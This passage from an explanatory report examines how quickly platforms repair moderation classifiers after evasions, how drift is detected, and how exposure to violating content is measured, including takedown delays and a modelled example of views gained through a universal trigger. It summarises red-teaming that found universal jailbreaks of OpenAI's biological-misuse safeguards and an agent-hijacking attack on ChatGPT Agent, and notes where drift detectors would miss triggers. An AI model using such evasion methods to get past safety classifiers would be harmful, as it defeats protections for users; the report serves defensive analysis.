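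Few-Shot Learner turns each label into a sentence and judges whether the post entails it. For example, it might judge whether "This is a call for violence" follows from the post "Does that guy need all of his teeth?" A new rule therefore needs a new sentence rather than a new classifier. Wallace and colleagues had found that adding a single word could change most of a model's answers on a similar task, but Meta reported no test of Few-Shot Learner against triggers.

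Meta claimed that the system could adapt to new content "within weeks instead of months". Neowin reports Meta's figures as about six weeks from training to deployment, compared with up to six months for older systems. These are Meta's own claims, and they exclude the time it needs to notice and confirm a problem before training starts. Going from six months to six weeks makes the process about four times faster. Meta predicted a much larger improvement, by "orders of magnitude", in the time from drafting a policy to enforcing it.

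Meta had tried the system on posts that discourage COVID-19 vaccination and on posts that come close to inciting violence. These posts were hard to classify because they were unfamiliar or indirect, not because the text had been altered to fool a classifier. Meta compared results with and without the system and reported that the system reduced views of such posts. It gave no figures for the reduction or for false positives, so outsiders can't tell whether faster adaptation led to more wrongful removals.

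### What OpenAI's "hours" covered

A platform that moderates with a large language model can skip some of the labelling by editing the written policy. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) claimed that this cut the cycle of policy changes from months to hours. Policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same set from the written policy without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, clarify the policy and repeat the process.

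With OpenAI's method, writing a policy and checking it against examples takes hours. To fix an evasion, a platform would also have to confirm the pattern, test the new wording on ordinary posts and recheck old posts. Semafor reported at the time that OpenAI's method was less accurate than experienced moderators but more accurate than people with light training.

For large volumes of posts, OpenAI suggested using GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model, which the platform would then have to retrain after each policy change. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) explain that a platform might want a smaller model because leading models often cost cents per request. At one cent each, a billion decisions a day would cost $10 million daily. They also argue that a model needs to answer within 100 milliseconds to check posts before publication.

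Their own model, CoPE, reads a written policy and has 9 billion parameters. They report that it answers in under 200 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, but that doesn't establish that it meets the 100-millisecond limit. The two lead authors work for Zentropi, which develops the model, so they have an interest in presenting older classifiers and general chat models as inadequate.

#### Updating a library of past cases

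Another way to avoid retraining is to give the system a library of past decisions. The model compares each new post with similar cases, and staff change its behaviour by adding or relabelling cases. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) described such a system at Meta in *Class-RAG* and called the quick update "semantic hotfixing". They built it to protect generative AI systems, but the same approach could work for posts.

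*Case as Judge* tests a similar system, CaseLaw, at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. The researchers collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women and sorted them into four risk levels. They then revised the policy, which changed the correct label for 10,000 of the posts. The table shows average precision and recall across the four levels before and after the revision.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
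|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 49.8% → 45.9% | 49.8% → 46.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% → 65.1% | 76.6% → 65.6% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% → 66.0% | 78.6% → 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% → 82.9% | 83.9% → 82.8% |

CaseLaw handled the change best. The model that relied on the policy in its prompt lost little accuracy, but its accuracy was already low. It was a mid-sized model working on subtle material, so a leading model might do better. Editing a prompt is quick, but a platform can't assume that the edited prompt will work.

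CaseLaw also needs more human work than its description as "training-free" suggests. If the policy revision changed a fifth of the labels in its 40,000-case library, as it did across the whole dataset, people had to relabel about 8,000 cases. At one minute per case, this would take 20 moderators nearly seven hours each. The study gives no update time, and it tested a policy change rather than an evasion. Adding cases of a new disguise would probably take less work than revising a fifth of the library, if the extraction model could recognise the disguise.

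### Repair times at Google and OpenAI

Google took longer to fix Gmail's spam classifier, and its fix was broader. Google (2023) described RETVec, a component that turns text into numbers while tolerating typing errors and deliberate character changes. Google tested RETVec internally for about a year and replaced the equivalent part of Gmail's spam classifier with it. It measured a 38% improvement in spam detection and a 19.4% reduction in the false-positive rate.

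Both percentages are relative to rates that Google didn't publish. If 38% means a relative increase in the share of spam caught, the old version caught at most about 72% of spam. Still, the change reduced both missed spam and false positives, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other. RETVec was a general defence, so the year of testing doesn't measure how long it takes to fix any one trick. Like Jigsaw's byte-level model, it should help most with altered spelling.

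OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a quick repair and a much longer one. The quick one began when testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attack that combined these flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. However, these were flaws in the product's security, not mistakes by a moderation classifier.

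The longer effort, which did involve classifiers, ran from May to August 2025. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the two teams met about once a week. The institute found universal jailbreaks, attacks that get many different forbidden requests past a chatbot's safeguards, much as a universal trigger gets many posts past a moderation classifier. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or its enforcement, and others led it to train the classifiers further.

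By the end of testing, finding a new universal attack took sophisticated methods and set off many moderation alerts. This is fairly good evidence that the repair was lasting, because the testers kept searching for new attacks. They also had access to internal policies and the monitoring models' reasoning, which ordinary attackers wouldn't have.

| Work | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: collecting and labelling examples for an older system | Several months | Company claim |
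| Meta: adapting Few-Shot Learner to new content | Weeks | Company claim |
| OpenAI: developing or changing a moderation policy | Hours | Company claim |
| OpenAI: fixing two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | One business day | Company claim |
| OpenAI: strengthening safeguards over repeated tests | May to August 2025 | Company claim, with no time for each fix |
| Google: testing RETVec internally | About a year | Company claim |

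No independent party measured any of these times. Twitch updated its filter but didn't say when staff found the weakness, so the time it took to respond is unknown.

### Noticing that a classifier has begun to miss things

A fast update helps only once someone has noticed the problem. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), people who work in moderation complain that companies focus on responding after harm has occurred. One participant said that most moderation happens "far too late".

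In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could detect when a classifier needs updating by comparing a recent batch of comments with an earlier one. The software tracks five signals and recommends an update if any of them rises above a set limit. The researchers tried it on two changes in data. In one, they trained a small classifier on older comments from the public Civil Comments dataset and tested it on comments from 2017. In the other, they trained the classifier on Jigsaw's toxic-comment data and tested it on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech examples that people wrote to challenge classifiers.

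| Signal | Needs human labels | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording has changed | No | No alarm | No alarm |
| More comments attack people's identity | Yes | Alarm | Not available |
| The classifier is less certain | No | No alarm | Alarm |
| The classifier predicts more toxicity | No | No alarm | Alarm |
| The classifier misses more toxic comments | Yes | Alarm | Alarm |

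Xin and colleagues conclude that a change in overall wording is too crude a signal, and their results support this. But on Civil Comments, only the signals that used human labels triggered an alarm. A platform doesn't have correct labels for new comments as they arrive, so it would have to wait for reviews or use a rougher substitute. The study doesn't show how well those substitutes work.

A universal trigger might be even harder for DriftGuard to detect, because it makes the classifier more confident that abusive posts are harmless, while DriftGuard checks for higher uncertainty and more predicted toxicity. If only a few users had the trigger, it would also barely change the overall wording of posts.

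#### Did the update help?

After an alarm, the researchers retrained part of the classifier on 800 recent examples. They favoured toxic comments that the classifier was likely to miss, but also included harmless ones it was likely to flag and some borderline cases. They compared this with an update on 800 randomly chosen examples, half of them toxic. The paper doesn't report the share of harmless comments that each version wrongly flagged, so the percentages below are rough estimates based on its other results.

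| Version | Civil Comments: toxic caught | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | DynaHate: toxic caught | DynaHate: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 84.5% | 22% | 71.1% | 63% |
| Random examples | 85.0% | 20% | 81.7% | 70% |
| Selected examples | 87.8% | 21% | 85.2% | 71% |

On Civil Comments, the selected examples produced a small gain with no apparent downside. On DynaHate, the classifier caught many more toxic comments but also flagged about 71% of harmless ones, too many for any platform to use it to remove posts automatically.

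Much of the DynaHate gain may come from how the thresholds were set. Xin and colleagues chose each version's threshold aiming to catch 85% of toxic comments, using old data for the original classifier but new data for the updated ones. Lowering the original classifier's threshold might therefore have produced much of the same improvement without retraining, but they didn't test this.

There is also a mistake somewhere in the comparison with random examples. On the same test set, a version that catches a larger share of toxic comments must miss fewer of them:

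missed toxic comments as a share of all comments = toxic share × (1 − recall)

Half of the Civil Comments test set was toxic, so the random update should have missed 0.5 × (1 − 0.850), or 7.5% of all comments. The paper reports 5.0%, which would make the random update better than the selected one (6.1%) at catching toxic comments, which the selected examples were supposed to improve. The DynaHate results contain the same contradiction. The advantage of choosing examples carefully is therefore less certain than the paper suggests.

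The experiments compared fixed batches, so they don't show how many hours or days the system would take to raise an alarm.

### Meta's new systems and smaller teams

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce newer AI systems over the next few years, once they consistently did better than its existing methods. It said the systems could adapt to regional code words, emoji meanings and slang in languages spoken by 98% of people online. It also said they would help it respond faster, including to real-world events, but did not say how many hours or days a response would take.

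The announcement included early results from Meta's own tests. The systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. In a broader test, one system reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

The newer claim of 13% fewer mistakes than people and 10% more violations found is an average. Comparing it with the 60% reduction for sexual solicitation suggests that the improvement is much smaller for some other content, although the tests may have differed. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a company spokesman gave these figures in July. Meta gave the same figures in November, attributing them to its "latest tests".

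If the 13% is a reduction in the error rate, a system that made 15% more decisions than people did would still make about as many mistakes in total. Meta hasn't published the error rates behind the comparison or separate results for disguised text.

Meta aims to have AI take over 90% of human review by the end of 2026, but press accounts differ on the scope of this target. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, describes it as replacing 90% of review staff, while other accounts limit it to certain types of content.

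Employees who spoke to the Guardian in November described "skeleton teams" and a process that had become "a mess". According to Dupré's summary of those interviews, one employee tried to contact teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Such staffing gaps could delay a fix even if the software is faster, because someone has to recognise a new evasion and decide how the policy should treat it. Meta disputes that its moderation is dysfunctional, and we can't tell from a few employees' accounts how common these delays are.

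The Decoder reports that Meta's language models learned from past decisions by human reviewers. If Meta uses fewer reviewers, it may also have fewer new decisions to train on when users change their methods, unless it collects them separately. The company says its experts will continue to train and evaluate the systems.

The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, welcomed parts of the plan. But in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including results from attempts to fool the models. These would help determine whether the new systems handle code words as well as Meta says.

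### Quick fixes and wrongful removals

Some Meta users have found it very difficult to get a wrongful decision reversed. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. It rejected their appeal a week later and told them they couldn't request another review.

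After hackers took over a Juneteenth organisation's accounts, Athenia Rodney lost them over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney got the accounts back only when the New York Times intervened. Constantin reports that by July, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

These cases are weak evidence against the newest models because Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. But the cases do show that wrongful decisions can last a long time when appeals fail, whichever system made them. Meta said in its March announcement that people would continue to play "a key role" in appeals against account bans.

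Rechecking old posts can suddenly create a lot of work for human reviewers. Suppose a platform receives 50 million comments a day and a new rule wrongly flags 0.02% of them, or 10,000. Applying the rule to the previous 90 days would wrongly flag another 900,000. A moderator who checked 500 a day would need 1,800 working days to review them all. The platform could instead start with comments that people are still reading and hide doubtful ones until someone has checked them. It should also record which rule led to each removal, so that if a rule turns out to be wrong, it can restore all the comments removed under that rule together.

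Appeals are one of the main ways to discover that a rule is wrong. If a similar model decides the appeal, it may repeat the mistake, and the platform will then count the wrongful removal as correct.

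## How much violating content users see

A violating post that gets past a classifier can keep collecting views while it stays up. Exposure is the number of times users view violating content before the platform removes it. Large platforms publish figures related to exposure, but these cover all violating content, including images and video, and don't separate out universal triggers or any other kind of evasion.

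### Prevalence and the violative view rate

Meta publishes an estimate of prevalence, the share of all content views that are of violating content. It makes this estimate by labelling samples of content for violations, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024).

YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, an estimate of the share of views that went to videos that broke its rules. Google takes a sample of views and sends the videos to reviewers, according to its *Transparency Report*. Because Google samples views rather than uploads, a video with a million views is far more likely to be included than one with ten. Snapchat publishes a rate of the same name.

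| Platform | What the figure covers | Period | Share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Adult nudity and sexual activity | April–June 2026 | 0.07–0.08% |
| Facebook | Violent and graphic content | April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |
| Instagram | Violent and graphic content | April–June 2026 | 0.14–0.15% |
| Snapchat | All violations | July–December 2025 | about 0.01% |
| YouTube | All violations except spam | October–December 2024 | 0.08–0.09% |

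The first three figures come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and the fourth from Snap. The companies apply different rules, so the table can't show which platform is safest. Even a rate of 0.08% means 800,000 views of violating videos in every billion views.

The table has little data on text, because nudity and graphic violence appear mostly in images and video. Bullying is closer to what a text classifier is built to detect, and its prevalence on Facebook was 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

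YouTube's rate covers views of videos, so an abusive comment with a trigger in front of it would not affect the rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* puts the number of comments YouTube removed from July to September 2023 at 894 million. Google had first published a figure about 51 million lower because of a reporting bug.

### Why the figures move

The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled between late 2024 and mid-2026, but Meta gave a different explanation for almost every change.

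| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce wrongful removals |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to its detection technology |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

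Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's change to the measurement rather than to what users saw. The same thing happened on Instagram the next quarter, when the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta said it "appeared to increase" because reviewers were labelling the samples differently.

Reviewers can have this much influence because violations are so rare. Suppose they recognise a share r of the violating views in a sample and wrongly label a share w of the harmless ones. If the true prevalence is π, they will measure

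measured prevalence = r × π + w × (1 − π)

If 0.08% of views were of violating content, reviewers who recognised 80% of violations and mislabelled 0.03% of harmless views would measure a prevalence of 0.094%. If training raised their recognition rate to 95%, they would measure 0.106%, even though users had seen the same posts. Google acknowledges in its *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* that the 95% confidence intervals it publishes don't cover reviewer error.

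Rates from before and after a rule change also aren't directly comparable. In January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate-speech policy to allow some posts attacking immigrants and LGBTQ people. Views of those posts stopped counting as violations, whether or not people saw fewer of them. YouTube tightened its gambling rules in early 2025, which Google says caused a slight increase in YouTube's rate.

YouTube changed how it counts video views on August 24, 2026, according to *YouTube to change how it counts video views* (Combs, 2026). Google did not apply an earlier change, to the view counts of short videos, in its transparency reporting. If it applies the new one there, rates of violating views from before and after that date won't be comparable.

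Outside researchers can count posts but usually not views. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, studied nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and after Meta eased its rules (The Star, *Watchdog*, 2026). Threats of violence rose from 1,800 comments to 7,600, and bullying and harassment rose from 15,700 to 39,900, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

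Meta wrote in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that prevalence was largely unchanged for most kinds of violation. This and the study's finding could both be right, because comments about 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people view on Facebook, and a count of abusive comments also rises if people comment more. The study concerns a platform that chose to enforce less, so it isn't evidence about evasion.

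### Removal before anyone looks

TikTok reports the share of removed videos that it took down before anyone viewed them and the share it took down within 24 hours of posting, according to *TikTok — Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, a third-party guide to the company's data. The 24-hour share was 93.4% worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and 94.4% in the first quarter of 2026, according to two IT-Online articles. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the earlier quarter, so about 11.6 million of them had been up for more than a day.

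The share of removed videos that had no views is a closer measure of exposure, but it leaves out how often the rest were watched. Suppose one platform removes 1,000 videos, of which 900 had no views and the other 100 had 10,000 views each. A second platform also removes 1,000 videos, of which 800 had no views and the other 200 had 10 views each. The first platform has the better percentage, but its removed videos had a million views in total, compared with 2,000 for the second. YouTube gives more detail by sorting removed videos into six bands, from no views to over 10,000.

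Like the companies' figures for automated detection, these percentages leave out posts that the platform never removed, so a trigger that kept thousands of posts up indefinitely wouldn't lower the percentages. Prevalence can include such posts because its sample also contains content that is still up.

### Removal delays in the EU database

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send a record of each moderation decision, called a statement of reasons, to a public database. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the records from 2024 to measure how long illegal content stayed up, by subtracting the date the user posted from the date the platform acted.

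For each platform they fitted a curve to the share of eventually removed content that was still up after t days:

share still up = e<sup>−t/τ</sup>

Here τ is the average delay.

| Platform | Records | Average delay (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

These are optimistic estimates, because some content stayed up much longer than the fitted curves predict.

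YouTube's figure mostly reflects copyright, which accounts for 92% of its records. For hate speech, which a text classifier might handle, the average delay was similar on the two platforms, at 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. TikTok's average for harassment was 4 days.

TikTok's 6-day figure and its claim to remove about 94% of videos within a day describe different content, though they seem hard to reconcile. On the fitted curve, only about 15% of the illegal content would be gone after a day. Platforms attribute more than 99% of the decisions in the database to their own terms and conditions, and Truong and colleagues studied only the small remainder that platforms had labelled illegal. Platforms may remove easy cases quickly under their own rules, which would leave slower, more contested ones in the illegal category.

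The database has other weaknesses. Platforms fill in the records themselves, and Truong and colleagues had to discard 2,949 TikTok records that gave the posting date as January 1, 2000. They excluded X because its data looked suspicious, a problem earlier audits had also raised. According to RecurPost's *How to read a platform transparency report without being fooled* (2026), the field for automated detection was reversed in some Google Play records from September 2023 to May 2026.

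Most of the delay seems to come before the platform knows about the content. Platforms report a median response time of under 24 hours after they are notified, so Truong and colleagues infer that illegal posts spend much of their time online undetected. A legal deadline that starts at notification can't shorten the time before it.

### Content half-life

Removing a post prevents only the views and responses it would have attracted afterwards, so the benefit depends on how quickly people lose interest. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) describes this with the content half-life, the time a post takes to attract half of its direct responses. It cites half-lives of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube.

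Their model treats a discussion as a self-exciting process, in which each post can prompt more posts, much as one infected person can infect others. The expected rate of new posts at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − t<sub>i</sub>; m<sub>i</sub>)

where μ is the rate at which people post spontaneously. The sum adds the influence of every earlier post i, which someone with m<sub>i</sub> followers published at time t<sub>i</sub>. That influence depends on the post's age s:

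φ(s; m) = κ m<sup>β</sup> / (s + c)<sup>1+θ</sup>

κ stands for the quality of the post, β for how much the number of followers matters and θ for how quickly people forget the post. The constant c, which the researchers set at 30 seconds, allows for the time before people react.

From this they calculate n\*, the average number of further harmful posts that one harmful post directly prompts if it stays up. Removing it after a delay Δ lowers the number to n\*<sub>Δ</sub>. Those posts prompt others in turn, so the chain contains 1 / (1 − n\*) posts on average, counting the first. The share of harm that removal prevents is therefore

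harm reduction = (n\* − n\*<sub>Δ</sub>) / (1 − n\*<sub>Δ</sub>)

If n\* is 0.75, each chain averages four posts. If removal lowers it to 0.5, the average is two, a harm reduction of 50%.

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022: 479,051 with the hashtag #climatescam and 278,899 with #americafirst or #americansfirst. The median n\* was 0.75 for the first topic and 0.44 for the second, with half-lives of about 7 and 14 minutes. Putting those medians into the formulas gives these approximate reductions:

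| Delay before removal | #climatescam | #americafirst |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 44% |
| 1 hour | 47% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 16% |
| 24 hours | 29% | 13% |
| 7 days | 20% | 9% |

Much of the benefit of removing a post is lost within the first hour, and the rest declines slowly because a few people keep responding to old posts. Removal helps more with #climatescam, even though its posts have the shorter half-life, because each post prompts more posts, so removing one prevents a longer chain of them.

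The study is a projection, since no platform removed these tweets as part of it. The researchers didn't label individual tweets as harmful. They assumed that harmful and harmless posts on a topic spread in the same way, and that the platform would remove every harmful follow-up after the same delay. They measured harm by the number of posts, which is only a rough guide to views. They also treated 24 hours as the EU's limit, but Truong and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act requires only "timely" action.

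A post's half-life affects which part of a repair is most urgent. In the #climatescam data, a post has received about 82% of its direct responses after eight hours. Blocking a trigger at that point stops new posts from using it, but rechecking old posts has much less effect. Rechecking matters more on YouTube, where the half-life is days and an eight-hour-old post has yet to reach most of its audience.

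#### Two other models of delay

Truong and colleagues simulated a network of 10,006 accounts that posted and reshared messages and were linked as real Twitter users had been. When illegal content stayed up for less than nine hours on average, removal cut the number of times users saw it by about 95% or more. When it stayed up for one day on average, removal cut that number by about 60%. All five platforms in the audit were slower than that. The simulation leaves out posts that a platform recommends from accounts a user doesn't follow, and it assumes that illegal content is as appealing as other content.

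*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (2022) models stopping all posts that match certain search terms at once, which is closer to blocking a known string. In the model, doing this within 30 minutes reduced the total number of posts about a false story by 93.8%, and doing it after four hours reduced it by 55.6%.

The models measure different things, so their reductions of 29% and 60% don't contradict each other. For a trigger, the main question is how many new posts use it before the fix.

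### An invented evasion in numbers

A simple formula gives the scale of the problem:

extra views = attempts per hour × rise in pass rate × views per passed post × hours

As a made-up example, suppose people try to post 1,000 abusive comments an hour. Normally 10% get past the classifier, but with a trigger 60% do, and each comment that gets through collects 50 views. The trigger adds 1,000 × (0.6 − 0.1) × 50, or 25,000 views an hour.

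| Time until the fix works | Steady attempts | Attempts doubling every 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 24 hours | 600,000 | 1.4 million |
| 14 days | 8.4 million | Not realistic |

The last column assumes that the first eight hours produce 200,000 extra views, the next eight 400,000 and the next eight 800,000. A fix after 24 hours then allows seven times as many extra views as a fix after eight, compared with three times as many if attempts are steady. Facebook saw this kind of growth in the phishing attack, but it can't continue for long, because doubling at this rate would give more than 800 quadrillion views after 14 days.

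The formula assumes that people would have made the same number of attempts without the trigger, but a working trigger may attract more attempts. If attempts rose from 1,000 to 1,500 an hour, 900 comments would get through instead of 100. The trigger would then add 40,000 views an hour rather than 25,000.

It also counts all 50 views as soon as a comment gets through. In practice, some views come later, and comments posted before the fix keep getting views afterward unless the platform rechecks old posts.

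### Attributing views to an evasion

Even the two-week case might not show up in a published figure. If the platform had 10 billion content views a day, 8.4 million extra views over 14 days would be 0.006% of all views in that period, less than the width of the ranges Meta publishes. Over a 90-day quarter, they would be about 0.0009%, and a random sample of a million views would include about nine of them.

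The reviewers would also have to recognise those nine. A trigger probably wouldn't fool them, but an unfamiliar code word might. A reviewer who misses it will label the post harmless, so it will count towards the platform's success.

Automated measurement could make this worse. Meta announced in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. If the model that measures prevalence shares a weakness with the model that enforces the rules, a trigger could cause both to miss the same post. Meta hasn't reported that this has happened. But it credits language models with the fall in nudity on Facebook in the first half of 2026, and the planned change in measurement came at about the same time, so human labels for the same samples would be a useful check.

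Outsiders can't check the labels behind YouTube's rate. The company itself decides what counts as a violation, without an independent audit, as the NZ Herald noted when YouTube introduced the rate in 2021.

Published records don't show why a classifier missed a post. For hateful conduct, Meta reports prevalence, how much content it acted on, how much of that it found before users reported it, how much users appealed, and how much it restored. A TikTok record from May 2026, in the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), shows that the platform removed content for harassment after a report. It doesn't show whether the post fooled a classifier with a trigger, used a code word, or scored just below the threshold.

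A post that contains a trigger might have got past the classifier without it. In the invented example, 600 comments an hour get through with the trigger, but 100 of them would have got through anyway. Attributing all 30,000 views of the 600 comments to the trigger would overstate its effect by a fifth.

### What a platform would have to log

A platform could replace the invented inputs with measurements if it kept the following records.

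| Input | What to log |
|---|---|
| Attempts per hour | Every post containing the string, including blocked ones, with the time |
| Pass rate with the trigger | The classifier's version, score, threshold and decision for each post |
| Pass rate without it | The score of the same post with the string taken out |
| Views per passed post | Views by the hour, until removal |
| Hours | First use, first notice, the start of an effective fix, and the end of any recheck |

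Rescoring posts without the string is the most valuable of these steps because it separates the trigger's effect from the classifier's ordinary misses. The platform should use the classifier version and threshold in use at the time, since a later model may score the post differently. Staff would have to replace a code word with the ordinary word rather than delete it, and write a plain version of any post whose whole text is disguised.

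People would also have to label a random sample of the posts containing the string, because some will be harmless and views of those don't count as exposure to abuse.

The date a trigger was first used is hard to recover because nobody knows which string to look for until someone notices it. The platform would then have to search stored posts, including those it blocked and those users deleted. Keeping all of these posts raises privacy problems, so the platform might keep a random sample for a limited time and accept a less exact date.

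Truong and colleagues want the EU database to include the time of detection or notification, along with views, reshares and a way of linking decisions about the same account without identifying its owner. The time of detection or notification would let outsiders separate how long a post went unnoticed from how long the platform then took to act. They would still need a field that groups posts by the evasion they use. Platforms could fill this field with a code number and share the trigger string only with approved researchers, so that the database doesn't become a source of working triggers.
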